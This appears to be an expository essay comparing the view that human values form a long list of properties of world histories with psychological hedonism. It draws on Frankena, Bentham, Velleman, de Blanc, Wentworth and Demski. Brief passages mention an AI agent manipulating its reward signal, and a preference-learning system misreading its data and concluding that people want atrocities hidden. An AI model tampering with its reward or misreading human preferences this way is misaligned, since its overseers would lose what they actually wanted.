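# Human preferences as a long list of properties of world histories, and whether pleasure and pain could replace it

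## Two hypotheses about what people ultimately want

People want most things because they lead to something else. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long disagreed about what people want for its own sake. One hypothesis is that people want many things for their own sake, including friendship, knowledge, fairness and freedom, and that no short description covers them all. The other, called psychological hedonism, is that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain, and want everything else for the pleasure it gives or the pain it prevents.

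### Wanting something for its own sake

Nora is taking a bus to visit her friend Paul in hospital. If someone asks why she is taking that bus, she will say that it goes to the hospital. If they ask why she wants to see Paul, she will say that he is lonely and a visit will cheer him up. If they ask why she wants to cheer him up, she may have nothing to add, because he is her friend and she wants him to be well for its own sake. Or she may have one more answer, which is that she will enjoy seeing him smile and would feel guilty if she stayed at home. If they then ask why she wants to feel pleased and not guilty, she will probably have no answer.

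Nora's desire to catch the bus is instrumental because she wants to catch it only for the sake of something else she wants. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses the word "basic" for a desire that a person has independently of any thought about what else its object might bring about. One act can serve several intrinsic desires at once, since Nora may also have promised to come and may care about keeping her word. She can also want the same thing both intrinsically and instrumentally, as when she wants Paul's company for its own sake and also because she hopes to get a book back from him.

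Similar questions can be asked about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes someone who says that it is good to help people in need because it is good that their needs be satisfied, perhaps because this brings them pleasure. We can keep asking what is good about each answer until he reaches something that "just is" good. His answers show what he thinks is worth having, while Nora's show what she wants, and a person might want things that are not worth having or fail to want things that are.

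### Preferences, utility functions and world histories

A desire has one object, while a preference compares two. Nora prefers one outcome to another when she would rather the first happened. Economists often tie preference to choice. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz summarises the common view that an agent prefers X to Y if she is disposed to choose X when Y is also available.

If a person's preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. Suppose Nora would rather visit Paul than telephone him, and would rather telephone than do neither. The numbers 10, 2 and 0 represent that ranking, and so do 25, 9 and 5, which come from doubling the first set and adding five. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that if someone's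 preferences among gambles meet four conditions, some utility function represents them, in the sense that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Doubling every number and adding five doesn't change which gamble has the higher average. Only the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The numbers represent what she prefers and need not measure how happy any outcome would make her.

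The most inclusive outcomes are world histories, each of which is everything that happens in a possible world from beginning to end, including what no one experiences. Paul recovers and lives to ninety in one history, while in another he dies on Sunday and Nora never hears of it. A high-level property is a feature of a history stated in ordinary human concepts, such as that a friend is alive, that a promise is kept or that someone is in pain. One could also describe a history by the position of every particle at every moment, but nobody explains what they want that way.

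A person's property list is the set of high-level properties that determines how she ranks world histories. Its length is the number of kinds of property, not instances, so "my friends are alive" is one entry whether she has two friends or twenty. A property's weight is how much it adds to or subtracts from a history's value when the other properties are held fixed.

Psychological hedonism is the hypothesis that everyone's list has only two entries, their own pleasure and their own pain. Under this hypothesis, Nora must rank two histories equally if they contain the same pleasure and pain for her, however much they otherwise differ. If the long-list hypothesis is right, she may strongly prefer one of them.

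### The long-list hypothesis

*Complexity of Value*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, states the long-list hypothesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The hypothesis is therefore that no small set of rules reproduces what people care about. The desire to survive, for instance, explains many human actions, but not all of them.

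Program length and the number of entries on a property list are different measures. "Friendship" is a single entry, but a program that could recognise friendship in any world history might be very long. Someone could therefore believe the list is short and still think human values are complex.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with the hypothesis on that forum, points out in *Fake Utility Functions* that a utility function may contain any number of terms, and describes the human brain as implementing "a thousand shards of desire". In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he says that his own evaluation of a possible future depends on what states of mind people end up in and also on whether they got there by their own efforts or through someone else's hidden control.

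For a sense of how long and how mixed such a list might be, writers often turn to the philosopher William Frankena, in *Ethics* (1973), who set out eighteen lines of candidates for things good in themselves. He gave them in a single column. Sorted by subject, they come to this:

| Subject | Frankena's candidates |
|---|---|
| Being alive and well | strength and health; activity, consciousness, life |
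| Feeling | contentment, beatitude, happiness; satisfactions and pleasures, of all kinds or only some |
| Knowing | wisdom, understanding, knowledge and true opinion; truth |
| Beauty | aesthetic experience; proportion, harmony and beauty in the objects one contemplates |
| Character and other people | friendship, love, cooperation and mutual affection; virtues, or morally good dispositions; esteem, honour and a good reputation; justice in how goods and evils are distributed |
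| The shape of one's own life | freedom; novelty and adventure; security and peace; self-expression; achievement as one experiences it, and power; proportion and harmony in one's life |

Frankena warned that the entries overlap and that others could be added. He did not list religious experience separately because it presupposes that God exists, though he thought communion with God would probably fall under knowledge and love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the list conspicuously omits the value some people find in untouched wilderness or animal species. It adds that one could presumably draw up a matching list of evils.

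Philosophers reviewing such candidates often kept only a few. Plato ranked five ingredients of a good life in the *Philebus*, with measure at the top and painless pleasures of the soul at the bottom. G. E. Moore emphasised certain pleasures, beauty, aesthetic experience, knowledge and personal affection. W. D. Ross dropped beauty from a similar list and added moral virtue and the matching of happiness to what people deserve. He ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure. Nicolai Hartmann, by contrast, included everything in the table.

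LessWrong presents the catalogue as things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake. Frankena compiled it from the answers philosophers consider when they ask what it is rational to desire for its own sake, not from a survey of what people in fact desire. He also did not accept every entry as it stands. He thought that the experience of these things, rather than the things themselves, is good in itself, so knowing a truth may be good while a truth that nobody knows is not. The catalogue therefore shows what a long property list could look like, but it does not measure anyone's preferences.

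### The hedonist hypothesis

The best-known statement of the rival view opens Jeremy Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham wrote that nature has put mankind "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and that these two alone show people what they ought to do and also determine what they will do. He used the word "utility" to mean a thing's tendency to produce happiness or prevent unhappiness, whereas a modern utility function is not defined in terms of happiness.

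Psychological hedonism concerns only what people ultimately desire, so it does not need the stronger claim that pleasure and pain determine all action. It is compatible with the fact that people sometimes fail, through weakness of will, to do what they are most moved to do. It is also compatible with the fact that they misjudge what will please them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who steps under a shower expecting pleasant warmth and gets scalded.

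Hedonists understand pleasure broadly. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, counts the pleasures of falling in love, solving a problem, helping a friend and reading a novel along with those of chocolate and sex. A psychological hedonist can therefore agree that people spend their lives pursuing nearly everything in Frankena's table. The disagreement is over which of these things people want for their own sake. For the hedonist, Nora's desire that Paul be well is instrumental, and her intrinsic desire is to feel pleasure or avoid guilt. The pleasure has to be her own. If she wanted Paul to enjoy himself for his sake alone, psychological hedonism would be false of her, even though she would be desiring a pleasure.

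In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, de Blanc (2009) calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on what the agent will experience. Nora's future pleasure minus her future pain is one such function. The class also includes functions that aren't hedonistic, such as one that rewards variety of experience, pleasant or not. A function that counts living people is not perception-determined, because the number of living people can change without any change in what the agent perceives.

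These two hypotheses are not the only possible ones. Frankena recounts several theories on which everyone aims at one thing other than pleasure, such as power (in the sense of every kind of excellence of the human spirit) for Nietzsche and self-realisation for the idealist F. H. Bradley. If one of these theories were right, psychological hedonism would be false and the property list would still be short. So evidence that people want something besides pleasure is not by itself evidence that they want many things.

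### Psychological, ethical and prudential hedonism

Bentham's opening makes a claim about what moves people and a claim about what they ought to do, without separating the two. Philosophers now distinguish psychological hedonism, which is about what moves people, from two claims about value. Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Prudential hedonism, as Nelson (2020) defines it, is the claim that only pleasure benefits a person in itself and only pain harms a person in itself. Ethical hedonism in this sense concerns what makes the world better, while prudential hedonism concerns what makes a person's life go better for that person. Heathwood illustrates the difference with an undeserving person who receives a benefit. Her life goes better for her, but the world may be no better for it.

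Any one of psychological, prudential and ethical hedonism can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the people of some town want nothing for its own sake except their own pleasure and freedom from pain, so psychological hedonism is true of them. Suppose also that understanding is good for a person even when it brings no enjoyment, and that a fair distribution of goods makes the world better whatever anyone feels. Then prudential and ethical hedonism are both false, and the townspeople do not care about some of the things that are good. Frankena grants that even if people desire only pleasure as an end, it does not follow from this alone that only pleasure is good as an end.

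Suppose a father works nights to pay for his daughter's education. He wants her to flourish for her own sake, and he expects to be more tired and less happy as a result, so psychological hedonism is false of him. Prudential hedonism may still be true, because how well his own life goes for him may depend only on how it feels. Even then, ethical hedonism may be false. Ross imagined two universes with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. If the first is better, as Ross thought, then something besides pleasure and pain matters to the value of a world, even if nothing else matters to how well each life goes for the person living it.

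Ethical hedonism alone would be true if the father had the same desires but health were good for him in itself, and only pleasure made the world better in itself. His health would then benefit him even if he didn't enjoy it, but it wouldn't in itself improve the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which one can consistently hold that a villain's health is good for the villain but not intrinsically good.

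Psychological hedonism is the direct rival of the long-list hypothesis because both are claims about what people prefer. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can accept that most people also want other things, and consider those people mistaken.

### Acting on another person's preferences

Parents, doctors and guardians often have to act on what someone else wants. LessWrong raises the same problem for the designers of a powerful AI system, who would need to state what people want before they could build a system that acts on it. In most ordinary cases, both hypotheses give the same advice. A nurse who knows that Paul likes company should let Nora visit, whether he wants friendship itself or only the good mood that comes with it. The advice differs when an act would improve someone's feelings but damage something else she may care about.

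A commenter on de Blanc's essay described a case where a person's best friend is dying and there are two pills. The first cures the friend, but the person believes for life that he died, and they never meet again. With the second, the friend dies, but the person believes he recovered and moved far away, and occasionally hallucinates pleasant conversations with him. Suppose the person, Nora, is unconscious, and a doctor must choose for her based only on her preferences. If her list contains only her own pleasure and pain, the doctor should choose the second pill, which spares her the grief and adds the conversations. If her list also includes "my friends are alive", and this outweighs her grief and the lost conversations, the doctor should choose the first.

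The two descriptions can also imply different choices when nobody deceives anyone. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who loves Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would have a happy life if he kept these attachments. A pill would replace them with others and raise his lifetime well-being. If the gain includes a better balance of pleasure over pain, a guardian who thinks Arneson wants only that should give him the pill. A guardian who thinks his bond with Sam is itself on the list of things he wants must weigh its loss against the gain, and so needs to know how much the bond matters to him.

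## Why preferences range over whole world histories and their high-level properties

Paul's illness lasts a year, and Nora helps him through it. She might compare the ways that year could go by her own experiences, such as worry, boredom and relief, or by how things stand at the end, such as whether Paul is well. Or she might compare whole histories, including who did what, in what order, and what happened where she couldn't see it. A history contains both her experiences and the final state, so someone who cares about only one of these can still rank histories. The case for histories therefore depends on whether experiences alone, or final states alone, would leave out something people care about, and it doesn't require them to care about everything in a history.

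### Whether only future experiences can matter

In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, De Blanc describes and rejects an argument that people can compare only experiences. The outside world can affect Nora's decision only through her mind, so two situations that put her mind in the same state will lead her to the same decision. According to the argument, her utility function must therefore take states of mind as its input, and she can compare outcomes only by the experiences she expects to have in them. If Nora says that she would die to save others, a defender of the argument will answer that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

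De Blanc traces the mistake to confusing the mind that makes a decision with the future minds it imagines. When Nora considers a plan, she imagines several futures it might lead to, gives each a number, and averages the numbers, weighted by each future's probability. All of this happens in her present mind, but each imagined future also contains a Nora with a mind of her own. The number can depend on that Nora's pleasure, but it can equally depend on anything else in the imagined future, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. Her preferences among gambles can meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions either way.

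Suppose Nora is about to emigrate and will never hear of Paul again. She can pay for a treatment that raises his chance of survival from 20 to 60 per cent. Paying would make her slightly poorer, which lowers her utility by 1 unit, and she would feel neither pleasure from paying nor guilt from refusing. If her utility function counts only her own comfort, paying scores −1 and refusing scores 0, so she refuses. If it also gives 10 units to any future in which Paul lives, paying scores 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 and refusing scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she pays. Both calculations take place in her head and use the same information.

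This shows that a person could care about things she will never experience, but not that anyone does. As one commenter pointed out, a utility function that counted only the paperclips in one's field of vision would also be coherent. As for actual people, de Blanc thinks it unrealistic that someone could feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments. He suspects that brains register joy and pain in something like tally marks and so cannot register very large amounts, but he admits that he has no good reference for this.

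Another commenter used the case of the two pills to argue that people care about more than their experiences. The cure pill saves the friend but makes the chooser believe that he died. The illusion pill lets him die but makes her believe that he recovered, and she hallucinates conversations with him. In the original version, she is awake and knows what both pills do. The commenter presumes that people would choose the cure, and concludes that they want the friend to be healthy, not just to believe that he is. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences a person chooses, raises a similar question about a whole life.

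One commenter replied that if she can't tell the hallucinated friend from the real one, the hallucination may be as much a thinking being as he was. Removing the conversations from the story avoids this objection, because the illusion pill would still spare her the grief. A more serious reply comes from a commenter who defended the experience-based view of dying for others by suggesting that, at the moment of decision, shattering one's self-image might seem worse than death. Similarly, the person with the pills might choose the cure to avoid a moment of unbearable self-reproach. Her choice would then be consistent with caring only about experiences, but only if a few moments of self-reproach matter more to her than decades of grief.

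Another test in the same discussion removes the long-term distress. Would someone kill a stranger for $100 if a drug would then erase the memory and they could never find out what they had done? A person who cares only about future experiences would probably do it, as long as the killing itself didn't upset them too much. Others objected that almost nobody would admit to this, because it makes a terrible impression. The commenter agreed and changed the test from what people would say to what they would do, which is much harder to find out.

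Another commenter objected that an agent has only sense data to work from. If it cares about the state of the world, it must reconstruct that state from its perceptions, so any utility function it can calculate is a function of perceptions. This is true of Nora's estimates, since what she thinks a plan is worth depends on what she has perceived so far. But a perception-determined utility function depends on what she will perceive. In the pill case, her evidence when she chooses includes the description of both pills, so she can predict that the cure pill will leave her friend alive but convince her that he is dead. If she cares about him, that evidence favours the cure, even though taking it will make her later perceptions worse.

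People sometimes never find out whether they got what they wanted. John Wentworth writes in *The Pointers Problem* that he may want someone who went missing ten years ago to live out a happy life, and may never learn whether it happened, though he can estimate how well the wish is being fulfilled.

### What a final state leaves out

Final states include some facts that experiences leave out, such as whether Paul is alive at the end of the year when Nora doesn't know. But they don't include how those facts came about. Suppose Paul ends the year healthy, with a new kidney. In one history a stranger donated it, and in another a surgeon stole it from a patient who never found out and also ended the year healthy. The final states could be almost identical, but Nora would probably still care which history happened.

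A defender of final states could answer that the theft leaves traces, such as hospital records and the surgeon's memories. But then Nora would mind only the traces, and she should have no objection once someone had destroyed them. A better answer is that if the laws of physics are deterministic and also determine the past from the present, a complete description of every particle at the end of the year determines everything that happened before. To use that description, however, Nora would have to work out the past from it and rank each final state by what happened earlier, which amounts to ranking histories.

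The order of events can matter too, as Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) by comparing two imagined lives. One goes uphill, from a deprived childhood through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes downhill, from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to a midlife full of disasters and a miserable old age. Suppose both lives contain exactly the same moments of well-being, but in a different order. If we score each life in four stages, the uphill life might get 1, 2, 3, 4 and the downhill life 4, 3, 2, 1. Both add up to 10, yet Velleman thinks most people would consider the uphill life better.

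Velleman doesn't need everyone to prefer the uphill life. If the value of a life were the sum of how well off the person is at each moment, that preference would be a mistake, but it seems at least reasonable. One objection is that people who prefer the uphill life picture it with a larger total, perhaps because they assume that adults feel joy and misery more deeply than children do. Velleman doubts this, because he thinks that people asked for their reason would say that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, other things being equal. He also thinks that adding up well-being has an odd consequence. Someone who had read the first chapters of a biography, about a happy childhood, would have to regard its subject as already "fifteen years to the good", with a limit on how badly the life could now turn out.

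The philosopher Michael Slote applied the view that later years count for more in themselves to two politicians, one who reaches high office after many years without power and one who reaches it young and then loses power for good. Velleman imagines an aspiring politician who must choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. He suspects that the politician would be indifferent if told only the timing, but would start to care on learning that the later success would complete a slow climb, while the early success would come just before a collapse.

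Velleman concludes that a life's value depends on how its events are related, and that their timing only reflects this. The politician's hard years might end because he wins an election or because he wins the lottery and retires. He could be equally well off from then on, but only the election would make his earlier efforts worthwhile. Similarly, two people might each have ten bad years of marriage followed by equal happiness. One stays with the same partner and sees the bad years as the foundation of the happiness. The other divorces, remarries, and sees them as wasted. Velleman thinks these years can affect the value of the two lives differently even if the two people are equally well off at every moment. That last condition is hard to meet, however, because someone who regards ten years as wasted will probably sometimes feel regret.

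A time stream lists the level of something, such as pleasure, at each successive time. Someone who prefers rising pleasure to falling pleasure can rank lives by their time streams of pleasure, and a hedonist could have that preference without wanting anything except pleasure. But if the election and the lottery lead to exactly the same feelings at every moment, a person who still prefers the election must care about how events are connected, which a time stream of pleasure doesn't include.

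Other explanations of the uphill preference need only a time stream. Fletcher argues in *All's Well That Ends Well?* that how well off people are at the end of their lives contributes more to the value of the whole life than how well off they are at any other point. Trout cites research on memory by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Ed Diener in *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence*. People remembering an episode give heavy weight to its peak and end, so they may remember a holiday as far more pleasant than it was. If Nora's preference for uphill lives comes from the same habit, she might give up the preference once she understood this. If she kept it, it would still be part of how she ranks histories.

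Wishes about what happens after one's death are a simpler case. Suppose Nora wants her young niece to have a good life after Nora dies. Her preference is about a stretch of history that she won't experience. The state of the world when Nora dies doesn't settle whether her niece's life will go well. The state of the world centuries later may not settle it either, because the niece will be dead and there may be no trace of how she lived.

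It is less clear whether Nora is better off if her wish comes true, and if so, when. Some philosophers hold that death makes a person worse off before it happens, because it prevents desires the person had then from being fulfilled. Velleman rejects this, because we don't say that a man who died in the middle of his work fared worse and worse towards the end simply because he kept acquiring ambitions that would go unfulfilled. The shape of a life raises the same difficulty, and *When the Shape of a Life Matters* criticises an argument that a life's shape can be good for someone without being good for her at any particular time. These are problems about benefit, and Nora can prefer the history in which her niece thrives without settling when, or whether, she gains from it.

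People also have views about histories far longer than a life. Masny's *The Shape of History* compares two histories of humanity that contain the same periods in opposite orders, one running from hardship to flourishing and the other from flourishing to hardship. The same people could even live in both, with the same levels of well-being but at different times. Many people still judge the improving history better, and Masny thinks they are usually right, but not always. In a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. If later generations fare better only because storms and earthquakes become rarer, Masny finds the improving history no better than its reverse. He says the same of a world where culture stays the same and fruit and vegetables slowly become more delicious.

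Masny reaches a different verdict about equality. In one history, a lucky discovery of resources gradually makes an unequal society equal. In another, people neglect the equality they already have until it crumbles. The second history seems worse to Masny, even if the equal and unequal periods are equally long. He argues that destroying or neglecting certain valuable things, such as languages, traditions, works of art and relations of equality, is bad in itself, and that declining histories usually contain more of this. Masny is asking what makes a history better, not what people want, and his evidence is his own judgement of cases, which he expects many readers to share. If Nora shares it, the entry on her property list is closer to "people look after the valuable things they inherit" than to "things improve", and that property depends on how one period is related to the next.

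### The objection that some utility function fits any behaviour

The claim that people have preferences among world histories may seem empty because histories include so much. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues, following the researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour fits some utility function, because the agent might value the history that actually occurs above every other. Elsewhere AI Impacts describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could assign 1 to the twitch it actually makes in each situation, where a situation includes the entire past, and 0 to anything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe. A stone, for example, perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever the stone actually causes and 0 to everything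 else.

The same move can make inconsistent preferences look consistent. Suppose a driver prefers Alaska to Boston, Boston to California, and California to Alaska. No numbers assigned to the three places fit these preferences, because Alaska's number would have to be higher than itself. But a commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* observed that numbers can fit if the outcomes include where the driver is now. From Boston she wants to go to Alaska, from Alaska to California, and from California to Boston, so she drives in circles. If the outcomes are whole histories, she may value histories in which she keeps doing this.

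A list of properties rules out some preferences. Suppose Nora's list has ten entries, each of which a history either has or lacks. The entries allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and she must be indifferent between any two histories with the same combination. If she would give something up to get one rather than the other, the list is wrong. No list of ordinary properties such as friendship, fairness and pain would imply a preference for exactly the twitches that the twitching creature makes. A longer list rules out less, and a list rules out nothing if its defender adds a new entry whenever a choice doesn't fit.

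Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, deals with made-to-measure utility functions by making them improbable. He too defines utility functions on entire histories, and he treats each function u as a hypothesis about what an object s is trying to bring about. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the hypothesis:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

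Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would choose the object s. It is higher if s is good at bringing about what u values, and lower if many other objects would do just as well. Entropy, for example, increases around almost anything, so its increase around an object is poor evidence that the object wants it. P(u) is how plausible the utility function is before anyone looks at the object, and Oesterheld suggests making it lower for functions that take longer to describe. The function made for the twitching creature fits its behaviour perfectly, but its prior probability is tiny if the twitches follow no pattern, because describing the function then requires a record of every twitch.

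The same rule counts against a long list of properties. The list is more probable than psychological hedonism only if it fits what people do well enough to make up for its extra length.

However, we can't infer every entry on the list from behaviour. Wentworth points out that his choices don't show how much he values the happiness of people whose lives those choices will never affect. Defining preference by what someone is disposed to choose helps, since a person can have dispositions about choices she will never face. But an observer would still have to infer those dispositions from other evidence.

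### Properties as the person conceives them

People had preferences long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so the entries on their lists must be properties they use to understand the world. In Wentworth's model of human preferences, most of these properties are latent variables, which a person infers and doesn't observe directly. Light reaches Nora's eyes, she infers that Paul is smiling, and from the smile she infers that he is happy. She may be wrong, because what she sees may be a grimace. She wants him to be happy, whatever she infers.

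Nobody could inspect a whole history, but this model doesn't require it. To choose between two actions, an agent only needs to know how its utility would change with the things those actions affect. It doesn't have to calculate the rest, so it can value the happiness of people it has never met or thought about.

The properties Nora cares about belong to her picture of the world, but she wants them to hold in the world itself. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's picture, and what makes them correspond. He raises it for an AI system that tries to learn what people want by showing them images of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. People will rank a world low if they see mass graves in the images. If the images happen not to show the graves, people may rank that world as high as a peaceful one, and the system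 may conclude that they want mass killings to stay out of the news.

Some concepts seem to correspond to patterns in the world. Examining one tree gives information about other trees, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the pattern that "tree" refers to. Friendship is probably similar, since knowing that two people are friends helps predict how they will treat each other. But Wentworth also considers someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would satisfy this preference.

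Pleasure and pain are high-level properties too. A record of every particle's position has no separate entry for pain. Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that if utility depends only on the physical configuration of the universe, and the universe consists of quarks, then a utility function that depends on beauty or consciousness has to include a way of detecting them among the quarks. A hedonist's utility function would need fewer kinds of detector than one based on the long list, but it would still need a way of detecting pleasure and pain.

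### When the person's picture of the world changes

Preferences that depend on a picture of the world may stop making sense when the picture changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it is no longer obvious which states of the world achieve the goal. De Blanc calls the agent's model of what the world contains its ontology, and the loss of a well-defined goal an ontological crisis.

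De Blanc proposes to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. A utility function U assigns numbers to states in the old model, and a function φ translates each state in the new model into one or more old states, with a probability for each. The agent can then value a new state by averaging the utilities of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. To find φ, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model substitute for the other as well as possible. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the original model predicts. Both models should also predict nearly the same sensory inputs.

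He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect.

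A goal in the middle of the corridor would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give that position a utility of 1 and the new middle position a utility of about 0.5. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

People go through something similar. The wiki entry *ontological crisis* describes a person whose motivations rest on a very specific view of life and become obsolete, or even nonsense, when that view collapses. The person must then rebuild their preferences to suit their new view. For example, someone who wanted communion with God but stops believing in God might drop the wish, or might decide they had wanted awe or fellowship all along. De Blanc thinks we should find out how people reinterpret their values in such cases, and doesn't claim to know. The entries in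 a person's property list may therefore change when their picture of the world does.

Perception-determined utility functions have an advantage here, because the possible inputs to an agent's senses stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, avoids the crisis because it tries only to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory for artificial agents, because their builders care about changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate its reward signal without producing them. Human hedonists share part of this advantage. Nora's toothache will hurt just as much whatever she comes to believe about atoms. But she doesn't receive her pleasures as numbers through a labelled channel, and a new theory of the mind could change which of her states she counts as pleasant.

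### Histories that never end

If a history goes on forever, a very simple preference can be impossible to compute. In the procrastination paradox, as Demski presents it, an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. It can press on any day, so it loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow. But if it always waits, it never presses the button. A history can be written as a string with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that computes the utility has to search for the 1. If the string is all zeros, the program will search forever, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1.

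Demski's alternative, which draws on the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, is to value propositions directly, without first assigning utilities to complete worlds. In this framework a world is just a proposition so specific that it describes everything, and there may be no such propositions, because one might always be able to add more detail. Propositions about tables are on an equal footing with propositions about quarks. The values must fit together, however. If A can come true with B or without it, then

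V(A) = P(B | A) × V(A and B) + P(not B | A) × V(A and not B).

The agent with the button can then decide using probabilities, without ever having to evaluate an infinite string. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its situation is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Pressing immediately is worth 10, so the agent presses.

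A property list fits this framework easily, because "Paul recovers" and "Nora keeps her promise" are already propositions. A reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that it is a mistake to tie preferences to the latest physics, but was not convinced that anyone needs utility functions that can't be computed. The reviewer also thought that Demski had only hinted at a solution, since a complete one would have to specify the language the agent uses to form propositions and how it revises the values it assigns to them as it learns more.

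## How a list of properties produces a ranking

Suppose Nora wants only two things for their own sake, to be free from pain and to have other people's admiration, and suppose that each is all-or-nothing. To rank world histories, she first replaces each history with a short list that records whether she is in pain and whether people admire her. Histories with the same list rank equally, because they don't differ in anything she cares about. That leaves four possible lists, and a utility function gives each of them a number. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, uses these numbers:

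| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

A table like this can represent any ranking of the lists, but ten yes-or-no properties would require 1,024 numbers, too many for anyone to fill in offhand.

### Adding up separate contributions

Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis, usually replaces the table with a sum. If A1, A2, ..., An are the entries on a history's list, an additive utility function has the form

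U = V1(A1) + V2(A2) + ... + Vn(An).

Each V is a subvalue function, which turns one entry into a number that already includes the property's weight. If a missing property scores zero, ten yes-or-no properties need only ten weights. Those weights also give Nora a ranking of combinations she has never thought about.

The choice between the cure pill, which saves Nora's friend, and the illusion pill, which only comforts Nora, shows how the sum works. Suppose her friend's being alive has a weight of 10 and each unit of Nora's pleasure has a weight of 1. Nora would have 2 units of pleasure after the cure and 8 after the illusion.

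| | Friend alive | Own pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure pill | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Illusion pill | 0 | 8 | 8 |

She therefore chooses the cure. If she gave her friend being alive a weight of zero, the cure would total 2 and the illusion 8, and she would choose the illusion. Psychological hedonism is the special case of the additive formula in which every weight is zero except those on the person's own pleasure and pain.

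The cure ranks above the illusion only if w + 2 is greater than 8, so the weight Nora gives her friend's life must be greater than 6. If she chooses the cure, we learn that her friend's life is worth more than 6 units of pleasure to her, but not how much more. If she chooses the illusion, we can't conclude that she is a hedonist, since she might give her friend's life a weight of 5.

A property's contribution need not be proportional to its amount. A commenter on Schwarz's *Is value additive?* objected that people value each extra unit of most goods less than the one before. Schwarz replied that the subvalue can be, for example, the logarithm of the quantity. Going from £1,000 to £2,000 would then add as much as going from £10,000 to £20,000. The utility function is still additive as long as a given amount of money contributes the same number whatever the other properties are.

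### Counting the same thing twice

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates a common mistake with someone who is choosing between a small central flat for £800 a month and a larger suburban one for £600. She scores them like this:

| | Central flat | Suburban flat |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

The suburban flat ranks higher. But suppose she adds a line for the commute and another for how late she can get up, and on each line gives the central flat +1 and the suburban flat −1. The central flat now totals 0 and the suburban flat −2, so the central flat ranks higher, although nothing about the flats or her tastes has changed. She has counted the commute several times, because it was already part of what made the central location good.

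Location and rent are correlated, just as location and commute are, but they don't cause the same trouble, because she cares about paying less even when the location stays the same. She might be sorry to hear that her next flat will have 200 square metres, because such a flat is probably expensive or remote. The subvalue of that size can still be high, because it measures what the size contributes when location and cost stay fixed.

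*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses an extreme case of double counting. Suppose the value of "X and Y" always equals the value of X plus the value of Y. If Y is the same proposition as X, then "X and Y" is just X, so the value of X equals twice itself and must be zero, whatever X is.

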